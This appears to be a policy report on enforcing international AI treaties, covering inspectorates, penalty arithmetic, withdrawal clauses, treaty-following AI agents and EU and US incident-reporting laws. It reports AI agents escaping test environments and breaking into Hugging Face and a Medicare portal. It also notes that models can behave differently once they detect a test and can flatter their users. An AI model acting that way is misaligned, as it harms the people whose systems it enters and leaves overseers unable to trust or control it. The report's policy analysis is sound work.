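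The IAEA and the OPCW have both done better with declared activities than with secret ones. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large hidden nuclear programme while the IAEA was checking its declared material. Governments later agreed on a protocol that gives the agency wider access. The OPCW verified the destruction of every declared chemical stockpile by July 2023, yet its investigators concluded that Syria had used chemical weapons after joining. An AI inspectorate would probably have the same weakness, and chips are easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant.

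### A new body or a network of institutes

The Call for Control asked UN members to explore an international institution but left its powers open. Proposals for such an institution give it roughly the same jobs: setting and revising thresholds, approving test methods, keeping registers of chips and large models, inspecting sites, collecting accident reports and helping countries that lack experts. The technical body in the MIRI draft could also order a developer to pause a run, and several proposals would have an international laboratory do the most dangerous work. Scholefield and colleagues reject an exemption for such a laboratory, which is sensible because international staff could lose control of a system as easily as private staff could.

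One advantage of a permanent body is speed. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This is a good way to deal with a sudden gain in efficiency, because the threshold could change before ministers were able to meet, and they would still have the final decision.

The alternative is to rely on national institutes, which already exist in Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and France. The EU has an equivalent office. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. China has no single official institute, but researchers have identified five Chinese organisations that share the functions of one. National staff can hold security clearances and examine a model's inner workings without sending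 company secrets to an international office. Each institute would test the models developed in its own country, and the others would accept the results. Scholefield and colleagues also report a proposal for regional institutes to serve countries that cannot afford their own.

Mutual acceptance requires a good deal of trust. The American institute would judge American companies while its government wants them to stay ahead of China, and a Chinese institute would be in the same position. Neither could easily tell whether the other had tested the model that its companies use or a safer version. Secure hardware may one day prove that the tested model and the one in use are identical, but Ansari finds that the technology does not yet work across the many chips that a frontier model needs.

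A third option is a body that certifies governments instead of companies. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an International AI Organisation that would check whether each state enforces agreed standards. Certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The organisation would need far fewer staff than one that tested every model, and it would let each country choose its own laws. But it would learn about a laboratory mostly through the government that supervises it, and that government might be protecting the laboratory.

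A combination of national institutes and a small international inspectorate would probably work best. The institutes would test the models, since they have the experts and the legal access. The inspectorate would keep the register of test reports and accidents, check the institutes' work, and visit test sites at short notice with staff from several countries. Scholefield and colleagues, who otherwise rely on the network, also think international inspectors might reduce suspicion between states. If the British and French governments agreed, the inspectorate could gain experience at Google DeepMind in London and Mistral AI in Paris before any American or Chinese laboratory let it in.

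## Penalties, dispute settlement and withdrawal in treaties

An inspectorate can report that a state has broken an AI treaty, but the report will deter violations only if governments expect to suffer consequences. Treaties have tried to impose consequences in several ways, but most also let a state withdraw, sometimes before those consequences take effect.

### When cheating does not pay

A government that simply compares gains with losses will comply if

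p × L > G

where G is what it would gain by cheating, L is the loss that others would impose on it, and p is the chance that they catch it and impose that loss. The last figure combines two chances. Suppose inspectors would find a secret training run four times out of five, but other governments would go through with the penalty only one time in four. Then p is 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2, and the penalty has to be more than five times the gain.

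The figures below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Breach | Gain from cheating | Loss needed if p is 0.5 | Loss needed if p is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding an accident | $100 million | $200 million | $500 million |
| A banned training run that yields a better product | $10 billion | $20 billion | $50 billion |
| A lasting lead in AI | $1 trillion | $2 trillion | $5 trillion |

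Governments could plausibly impose the losses in the first row and perhaps those in the second, but not those in the third. The United States bought about $440 billion of goods from China in 2024, and China would lose much less than that each year if those sales stopped, because its exporters would sell some of the goods elsewhere.

Penalties for breaching an AI treaty may also come too late. A state might finish a training run and start using the model before any tribunal had met. If the model made the state richer or better armed, other governments would find that state harder to punish.

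The usual answer is that states deal with one another year after year, so a cheat loses the benefits of future cooperation. Suppose a state gets c in each year that the treaty holds, n in each year after it collapses, and d in the one year in which it cheats. If the others respond by abandoning the treaty for good, the state complies as long as

d − c ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × (c − n)

where δ is how much it values next year compared with this one. If δ is 0.95, the fraction equals 19, so even a cheat worth 19 times the yearly benefit of cooperation would not pay. But this depends on n being smaller than c. A state that used its year of cheating to gain a lasting lead might do better after the collapse than it did under the treaty. The right-hand side would then be negative, and a threat to abandon the treaty would have no effect.

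*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) uses a similar model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even a permanent return to high tariffs cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The model also shows why retaliation in kind may be too small. A punishment must harm the violator at least as much as the violation benefited it, and that benefit may be far more than the victim lost.

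These calculations assume that a lead in AI is worth having. A government that expected the race to end in a system nobody could control would see little gain in winning it, and might comply without any threat. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, therefore expects governments that believe more strongly in large-scale AI risk to care less about preserving their sovereignty. Finke points out that fear of nuclear war led states to accept international inspections they might otherwise have found too intrusive.

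Drafters can also reduce G, the state's gain from a violation. If a banned training run takes 100 days and inspectors stop it on day 30, the state has spent a lot of money on an unfinished model. For a treaty that limits training, early detection may therefore deter more than a heavier fine would.

### Help before punishment

The compliance procedure of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is based on the assumption that a state in breach may need help. A state can report its own failure to a committee of ten parties, which looks for the cause and recommends a response. The parties may offer assistance, issue a caution, or suspend some of the state's rights under the protocol, such as access to funding or trade in the controlled gases.

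Russia tested this procedure in 1995, when it told the other parties that it would miss the January 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The parties restricted its CFC exports and linked aid to its progress, and donors paid to close the factories. Russia stayed in the protocol and stopped production in December 2000, nearly five years late.

The Montreal Protocol has the best overall record of any environmental treaty. *Lessons for COP30*, an article on Earth.Org, credits it with phasing out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. But violations of the protocol can be detected in the atmosphere, whereas a secret AI training run would leave no such trace. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China by measuring the air in South Korea and Japan. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal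 producers, and the emissions fell.

An AI treaty could use the same procedure for states that lack inspectors or have misunderstood a technical rule. It would work for a government that discovers a badly contained test at one of its laboratories and reports it, but would do little about a government that ordered the test and wanted to keep it secret.

### Trade limits on states that stay out

The Montreal Protocol also gave countries a reason to join. From 1990 its parties could not import the main gases from non-parties, and later they stopped exporting to them. A non-party could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the protocol's standards. South Korea joined in 1992, partly to protect its trade. Taiwan could not join, but followed the rules for the same reason.

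The restrictions worked because most of the large producers and buyers had already joined the treaty. An AI treaty could most obviously restrict trade in advanced chips. If all the countries that design and make them were members, they could refuse to supply states that stayed out, and new suppliers would struggle to replace them. But American companies design most of these chips, so if the United States stayed out, the members would have to restrict trade with their own main supplier.

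### Tribunals and authorised retaliation

Before anyone can impose a penalty, somebody has to decide that a breach occurred. Treaties often leave this to negotiation, which lets the accused state deny the breach. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives each party the right to take many disputes to arbitration, and the case proceeds even if the other side refuses to take part. The Philippines brought a case against China in 2013 over the South China Sea. China refused to take part, so the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea appointed the arbitrators China should have helped to choose. In 2016 they ruled largely for the Philippines. China rejected the award and has kept its bases on the disputed reefs, and the treaty gives the Philippines no means of enforcing the ruling.

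The World Trade Organization can authorise the winner of a dispute to retaliate. The two sides must first consult, usually for 60 days, and the retaliation may not exceed the harm the winner suffered.

The threat of retaliation got the United States to drop its steel tariffs in 2003, but the tariffs had been in place for about 21 months, and the United States paid its trading partners nothing for that time. WTO remedies normally don't cover past harm, so a government can breach the rules until it loses the case and then stop.

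In Brazil's case over American cotton subsidies, arbitrators allowed Brazil in 2009 to retaliate, by an amount that came to more than $800 million for that year. The United States agreed to pay Brazil about $147 million a year not to retaliate, rather than end the subsidies straight away, and settled the dispute in 2014 with a further $300 million. This was tolerable for cotton because money can make up for lost sales, but a rule on containing dangerous AI tests would fail if a rich country could pay to go on breaking it.

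The WTO's equivalence rule is a second problem for AI. It limits retaliation to the harm done to the complaining state, but deterrence depends on the violator's gain. If a state's secret training run gave it a large lead and did no immediate damage abroad, the equivalent retaliation would be close to zero.

The failure of the Appellate Body also shows how a state can disable a penalty without leaving the treaty. In December 2022 panels ruled that national security did not justify American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed the next month to the body whose appointments it had been blocking, and the rulings have had no legal effect since. The European Union, China and other members have made a separate arrangement for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined it. An AI treaty could guard against the same tactic by making a panel's decision final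 if nobody hears the appeal within a fixed time. It could also let an outside official fill vacancies, as the law of the sea treaty does. National security would be a harder loophole to close, since governments could plausibly use it to defend almost anything they did with a frontier model.

### Referral to the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency has no significant penalties of its own. When it finds a serious breach, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions on behalf of all UN members.

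The IAEA reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in February 2003. The Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, after the country had tested a nuclear weapon. North Korea tested five more by 2017, despite ever tighter sanctions. By then it had the weapons it wanted, and the Council could only make them more expensive to keep.

Iran's case went somewhat better. The Agency reported Iran in February 2006, and the first UN sanctions followed that December. These sanctions, together with American and European measures against Iranian oil, helped bring about the 2015 deal, in which Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium. The deal also included a way around the veto. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, but none could use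 its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then exceeded its limits. In 2025 Britain, France and Germany used the procedure and the sanctions formally returned, though Russia and China refused to recognise them.

An AI treaty could reverse the veto in the same way, so that a benefit such as access to chips or shared research would stop automatically unless a majority voted to continue it. If the penalty were to come from the Security Council, the permanent members would still have to agree to this arrangement at the start. The treaty also could not force them to apply a penalty they considered illegitimate.

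### A committee that cannot punish, and a penalty that nobody paid

The Paris Agreement on climate change has a committee of 12 experts to promote compliance. The article that established the committee requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". If a government fails to submit its climate plan, the committee may discuss the problem with that government, recommend an action plan, or publish a finding that the climate plan is missing. The committee does not judge whether climate plans are ambitious enough.

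Governments had until February 2025 to submit new plans, but Finke notes that only 57 of the 194 parties had done so by that September. Embarrassment was not enough to make most of them meet the deadline, even though submitting a document is much easier than cutting emissions.

The Kyoto Protocol's stricter approach had already failed. A country that exceeded its emissions limit for the first period had to make up the excess in the next one, plus another 30 per cent. Canada, which was far above its limit, gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later, about two weeks before the first period ended, so it never faced the penalty. A treaty that allows withdrawal cannot impose a penalty much worse than the consequences of leaving, because a state can leave instead.

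### Criminal liability for individuals

A state may gain a great deal from a banned training run, but the manager who orders it might gain only a bonus. Punishing the manager could therefore deter a breach even if no feasible penalty would deter the state. The main precedent is the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, but only if national authorities are unwilling or unable to do so properly (the principle of complementarity).

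In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, Pearce recommends the International Criminal Court as a source of lessons for an AI treaty. Pearce does not propose trying AI developers in The Hague, and thinks governments are unlikely to agree to that. But the Court's principle of complementarity could determine which cases an international body takes and which it leaves to national regulators. Pearce also points to the Court's detailed rules on cooperation, because the data centre, staff and company involved in a single breach may be in three different countries. Without international oversight, a company could do forbidden work in a country with lax rules and sell the result in one with strict rules.

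The International Criminal Court (ICC) can prosecute only people, while companies make most decisions about frontier models. Pearce accepts this difficulty but still thinks a treaty should include some penalty for developers. A larger obstacle is that the Court has no police. Mongolia, a member, did not arrest Vladimir Putin when he visited in September 2024, although the Court had issued a warrant for him. The United States, China and Russia are not members.

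The International Criminal Court has a good rule on withdrawal, under which it keeps jurisdiction over crimes committed while a state was a member. The Philippines left in March 2019, but in March 2025 its police arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte and sent him to The Hague over alleged crimes from before the withdrawal. An AI treaty could likewise apply its penalties to breaches committed before a state left.

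### Do treaties change what states do?

The broadest evidence on the question is discouraging. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) gathered every study they could find that measured the effects of a multilateral treaty. Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, describes a ten-year project in which the researchers searched 11 databases and sifted 24,096 records to find 224 such studies. They converted the results to a common statistical scale so that they could compare different kinds of effects, such as a fall in tariffs and a fall in child labour, and combined the figures from 82 of the studies.

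Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a briefing for policymakers, that only treaties on trade and finance had consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security showed no measurable effect overall. Of four features that drafters can choose in these five fields (complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement), only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are probably not worth the effort without enforcement.

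This is a serious warning for anyone drafting an AI treaty on the Paris model, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. Most of the studies were not experiments, because treaties are not assigned to countries at random, and states may put enforcement into treaties they already intend to keep. The timing of the effects also suggests that penalties are not the whole explanation. The effects were largest when states signed, smaller when they ratified, and absent when the treaty took legal force, which is when most penalties first become available. Hoffman's explanation is that negotiating and signing change what governments regard as normal. If so, the negotiations may produce some of the effect that drafters expect from sanctions.

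States that join a treaty may be the ones that would have behaved well without it, so their compliance may not be due to the treaty. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005) argues that a treaty can both screen out states that are unlikely to comply and constrain those that join, so evidence of screening does not prove that the treaty has no effect.

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that states tend to keep their agreements. Officials lack the time to reassess the pros and cons of every rule, so they comply by default, and anyone who proposes an open violation has to persuade their colleagues. States have also usually shaped the treaty to fit their interests before they sign. Breaches often happen without anyone deciding on them, because the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the money or staff to comply, or social and economic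 conditions have changed. Chayes and Chayes considered sanctions expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful use, and favoured clearer rules, technical help and more openness instead.

Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove that states generally comply with their international obligations. It is unclear, for example, how to count Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They also warn that a treaty can fail even when its members comply. Members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high. A limit on AI training that every state respected could fail in the same way if it were set above the level at which training becomes dangerous.

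Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is often good but dispute the reason. They compare the argument to that of a school board member who hears few wrong notes at concerts in two districts and concludes that rehearsals do not matter. The orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier pieces. Governments also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating a promise they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore ask how "deep" a treaty is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty needs little enforcement because states gain little by cheating. They do not object to shallow treaties, but they doubt that deeper ones can succeed by the same methods.

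The disagreement matters less for AI than it seems, because an AI treaty could contain both shallow and deep promises. A duty to warn other states about accidents is fairly shallow. Most failures would probably come from confusion about what counts as an accident, or from regulators not hearing about one, and clearer definitions and trained staff would prevent many of them. A limit on training is deep, because it would stop the leading companies from doing what they most want to do. Help and persuasion would do little to protect such a rule, and there is no historical example of penalties large enough to protect it.

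### How states leave

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty as the treaty's text provides, or at any time if all the parties agree. If the text says nothing about leaving, the state normally cannot leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. If either exception applies, the state must give 12 months' notice. A state may also leave because of an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances, but only under strict conditions.

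Arms control treaties usually go further and include a supreme-interests clause, which lets a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must describe the events, but it judges for itself whether they are serious enough. The table sets out several withdrawal clauses.

| Treaty | Notice | Reason required? | Use so far |
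|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Yes | North Korea, in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | Yes | The United States, in 2002 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months, and longer if the state is in an armed conflict | Yes | None |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | No | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone in 1936 |
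| Paris Agreement | 1 year, after an initial 3 years | No | The United States, twice |
| Montreal Protocol | 1 year, after an initial 4 years | No | None |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X says three.)

North Korea's exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how badly a withdrawal clause can work. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended the notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was lifting the suspension and that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. Many parties do not recognise the withdrawal. Their objection has made little practical difference, because North Korea already had a working reactor when it joined the treaty in 1985, and while it was a member it built a plant to separate plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel.

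### What should end a limit on AI

A treaty that caps the computing power used for training would raise the question of when to lift the cap, which drafters of missile treaties could mostly ignore. Finke examined eight earlier treaties or pairs of treaties and found that none set out criteria for declaring the goal achieved. They dealt mainly with states that wanted to leave early.

Finke compares several conditions for relaxing a cap. A fixed expiry date is easy to check, but companies could spend the final months preparing to race. A period without AI accidents is also easy to check, but it is little evidence of what would happen with stronger models, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose. The most accurate test would be progress in making AI safe and preparing society for it, but experts do not agree on how to measure that progress.

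The paper therefore proposes to impose the cap first and later settle the conditions for lifting it. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would draft conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of that period, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse. This sensibly avoids making a permanent decision with poor information, but a state that dislikes the cap could easily end it by rejecting every draft and refusing the extension.

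Finke would also let a state withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this length on a scenario in which NATO members and China have signed, and a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice when construction started could resume training at about the time the outsider was ready. In a sample of 86 international agreements, 28 per cent had notice periods of four months or less. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI.

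### Why missile-era notice periods fit AI badly

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, a short time in missile development. A state that withdrew still needed years to build a working defence, so its rivals had time to notice and respond. In AI, six months may be too long for some states and too short for others.

A 12-month notice period is too long for a member that has kept to the cap while an outsider has not. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If an outsider were a similar distance behind the members, the notice period would let it catch up and pass them while they were still bound. A government that expected this might leave without notice or refuse to sign.

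Finke's four-month notice period may be too short for the other members. A withdrawing member that already has its chips in place could start training without building anything. In the earlier example of a run on 29,000 chips, training took 100 days. A state could therefore give notice, secretly begin the run on the same day, and have a finished model before it was legally free to start. A state that waited for the notice period to end could still have one about seven months after giving notice. The others would have that long to renegotiate the treaty, strengthen their defences or begin a race of their own.

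A single notice period cannot meet both needs, but a treaty could set different periods for different cases. A member might be allowed to leave quickly if the treaty's inspectors confirmed that an outsider was about to exceed the cap, and have to wait a year otherwise. Inspections should continue and chip clusters should stay sealed until the last day, to stop a state from using the notice period to get a head start. The treaty could also require a departing state to return chips or research it had received as a member, whereas North Korea had no comparable obligation to its neighbours when it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

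### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Penalties are meant to deter states from breaching treaties. A more speculative way to prevent breaches is to give states treaty-following AI agents. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, defines these as systems that generally carry out their users' instructions but refuse any act that would violate a designated treaty. The article builds on an earlier proposal for agents that follow domestic law.

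The article mainly concerns agents that governments will use for work such as intelligence, logistics and cyber operations. It predicts that loyal but lawless agents will make treaties harder to keep. Human officials sometimes refuse an illegal order or leak it to the press, and they may fear prosecution. An agent without these restraints could break a treaty whenever that seemed to help its government, even without an order. Other states could not tell whether the government had ordered the breach, and would probably assume that it had.

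One possible version of a treaty-following agent would work like this:

1. The agent receives a goal and checks whether the goal or any planned step raises an issue under the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provision and considers the plausible meanings.
3. If the text is unclear, it looks at other rules of international law or at the rulings of a body that the treaty has named.
4. It estimates how likely the act is to be a breach, and compares this with a level of legal risk that the parties have agreed to accept.
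5. It refuses if the risk is too high, and otherwise continues or suggests another way to reach the goal.

Suppose a treaty forbids attacks on hospital networks, and an intelligence agency tells its AI agent to collect data from a foreign server. If the agent finds that the server belongs to a hospital, it should stop. The main attraction of the idea is that other states would get some protection without reading the agency's orders. Governments have often rejected arms control agreements because the inspections would have exposed too many secrets.

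The treaty would act as a constraint in the agent's design but would not make the agent a legal person. The article advises against legal personhood because it would blur the state's responsibility. It suggests instead that lawyers interpret the existing rules on attribution so that the agent's acts count as those of the state that deployed it.

The agent would be the first to interpret the treaty, probably thousands of times a day and without a judge. It could apply the Vienna Convention's ordinary rules, reading the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The parties could also write special rules for agents and set up an arbitral body to settle doubtful points. The article argues that independent human experts should keep the final word. This is essential, because otherwise two states could train their agents to read the same sentence in opposite ways, and each could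 truthfully claim that its agents had followed the treaty as they understood it.

Current models are surprisingly good at parts of this work. When researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, an international law contest for students, judges gave them average to superior marks. The arguments were weaker in legal analysis than in organisation. In another experiment, researchers asked models to identify rules of customary law. The models described the correct method and gave plausible answers, but further questioning showed that they had run a general literature search that included reports by non-profit groups. A model's account of its reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to how it reached a decision.

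This is more worrying in an agent that works for one side, because training tends to make models agree with their users. Such an agent might adopt a strained reading of the treaty that suits its government. Models can also behave well when they detect a test and differently afterwards. The article treats these as problems for further research and concedes that today's agents are too unreliable for the scheme.

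Even if an AI agent followed treaties perfectly, a government could give a forbidden task to another agent, a different department, a contractor or a human hacker. The other parties would also need proof that the agents in use were the ones they had tested, which nobody can yet provide for frontier models. Treaty-following agents thus replace the need to watch everything a government does with a need to check every agent it runs.

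The scheme also would not have covered the accidents of 2026. Its main version applies to agents that states deploy, but private companies were running the ones that entered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. The text could easily be extended to companies. However, those agents had already gone beyond the limits of their tests, and a developer that cannot keep an agent inside a test environment has no good reason to expect it to comply with a treaty.

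## Enforcement through national law and market access

A treaty's penalties would normally fall on a government, but a private company ran the agents that entered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. Penalising the company itself requires national law or a contract. Legislators can also turn a commitment that was not binding on any state into law, and some have already done so for incident reporting.

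### From a treaty to a company

In some countries, courts can apply a treaty directly. Under the Dutch constitution, treaty provisions that bind everyone override conflicting statutes. But a Dutch judge could enforce an AI treaty against a company only if the wording was precise and addressed to companies, and most treaties address governments. If a clause began "each party shall require developers", the judge could not enforce it against a developer until the Dutch parliament imposed the requirement.

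In Britain, a treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament passes an act. American courts apply some treaties directly but not others. In 2004 the ICJ ordered the United States to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans. The police had not told most of them about their right to consular help. One of them, José Medellín, asked the US Supreme Court to enforce the order. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that the order bound the United States under international law but did not bind Texas without a statute from Congress, and Texas executed him that August. A treaty duty to report AI accidents would probably also need legislation before domestic courts could enforce it.

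The European Union's AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies in all 27 member countries without any national statute. It also applies to developers anywhere in the world that place their models on the EU market.

A contract can also make a promise legally binding. If a hospital's contract requires an AI supplier to report incidents within a day, the hospital can claim damages for a late report. But a contract usually protects only its parties, so it would be of little use to a third party whose server an AI agent had broken into.

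### Incident reporting in three laws

The signatories of the Paris Call committed to reporting incidents but did not set a deadline or specify who should receive the reports. Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have set deadlines and designated recipients.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for a report | Who can penalise a failure | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
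| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, and takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

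The EU's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations to have. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body. Fortune (2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons among the risks the Commission has in mind.

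The code of practice explains how to meet these duties. It allows two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Signing is voluntary, but signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to Space Daily. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but the Act still binds it. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

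California and New York set a higher threshold, 10^26 operations, and reserve their main duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Only the attorney general can sue under either law. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that discriminates and lets individuals such as rejected job applicants bring complaints, but it does not require anyone to report an escaped agent.

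For a developer with a turnover of $40 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, while California's would be $1 million for each violation. Suppose that hiding an accident were worth $100 million to the developer, and that each regulator had a 50 per cent chance of catching it and imposing the maximum fine. The expected fine would be $600 million in the EU and $500,000 in California. A developer that compared only these sums would report the accident to the European Commission and hide it from California, though publicity and lawsuits would add to the cost of hiding it.

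The Medicare break-in shows the limits of these deadlines. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August 2026. If all three laws had been in force and had covered the break-in, the company would have had to report it to New York by 15 August, to the AI Office by 17 August and to California by 27 August. It emailed the Australian agency on 10 September. However, the break-in probably did not count as a serious incident under the EU Act, whose definition covers deaths, major disruption and serious damage. Even a timely report would have gone to an office in Brussels, California or New York, and none of these laws requires the developer to warn a victim in Australia. Governments that promise to warn one another would therefore also need to require their regulators to pass these reports on.

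The American state laws also face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress could also replace them with a federal law, which would be an improvement only if that law imposed a comparable duty.

### Europe's first attempt to enforce its rules

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

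The Commission then turned to the summer's break-ins, and in October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring of model use. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), it sent the two companies more specific questions on 6 November, including how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies do file incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A reporting duty alone cannot fix that, because developers can only report incidents they notice.

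The Commission also has a legal problem because the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the Act required the report. Responding to sceptics in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepted that the rules do not apply during a test, but said that they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

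The official's reading makes sense as policy but stretches the Act's wording. Nobody placed the prototype on the market, and it is odd to say an agent did so by escaping. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, which gives the Commission another argument. OpenAI could reply that this refers to tests a company chooses to run in such conditions. The Commission would have a stronger case over any released model that took part in the break-in, because the exemption covers only work done before release.

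In mid-October Hardwareluxx reported that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty. A month later Virkkunen still described requests for information as the first step and said formal investigations could follow. She said several American states were also investigating. If the Commission fines a developer over an escaped test, EU judges will probably have to decide how far the Act reaches.

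Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that Finland and Estonia have asked for an EU response plan for serious AI incidents. Hungary wants a network of national contact points for cases where a developer loses control of a model, and a team of evaluators who already hold security clearance.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord has wider support among American developers than the Paris Call, but it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it as it stands.

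The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* finds that this year's agreements between the US government and the industry do not clearly make any agency responsible for judging whether companies keep their commitments, and set no threshold for failure. Without a threshold, an auditor could describe a company's controls but could hardly declare a breach.

American consumer law could give the accord some force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives its customers, for instance by advertising an independent audit that never took place. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and fine the company for breaking it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. The Cato Institute cites reports that the FTC is investigating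 OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

Companies also have reason to fear the government's informal power. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House task force on superintelligence, has said that the government would probably use the controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". This threat may well make companies keep the accord, but it may equally make them do things that are not in it, since no statute defines cooperation and the government need not publish its reasons.

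Competition law could hinder agreements among companies. In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, Huijts warns that a joint slowdown by leading developers could breach EU competition rules if it restricted innovation or kept newcomers out. He thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be lawful. A government that wants a common limit would do better to impose it by law than to leave companies to arrange it privately.

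### Market access as leverage

A country with no frontier AI developer can bar foreign developers from selling there, even though it cannot order them to change how their laboratories operate. Italy took this approach at the end of March 2023, when its data protection authority restricted ChatGPT over privacy. OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy, made changes that included an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data, and restored it about four weeks later.

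In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Emmanuel Macron proposed making market access conditional on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call, allAfrica reports. Taken literally, this would admit a company that signed and then did nothing, while shutting out a competitor that had excellent safety tests but refused to sign. A country could fix this by writing particular principles into law and judging companies by what they do. The EU already does this through the AI Act, so the idea would add more in countries without such a law.

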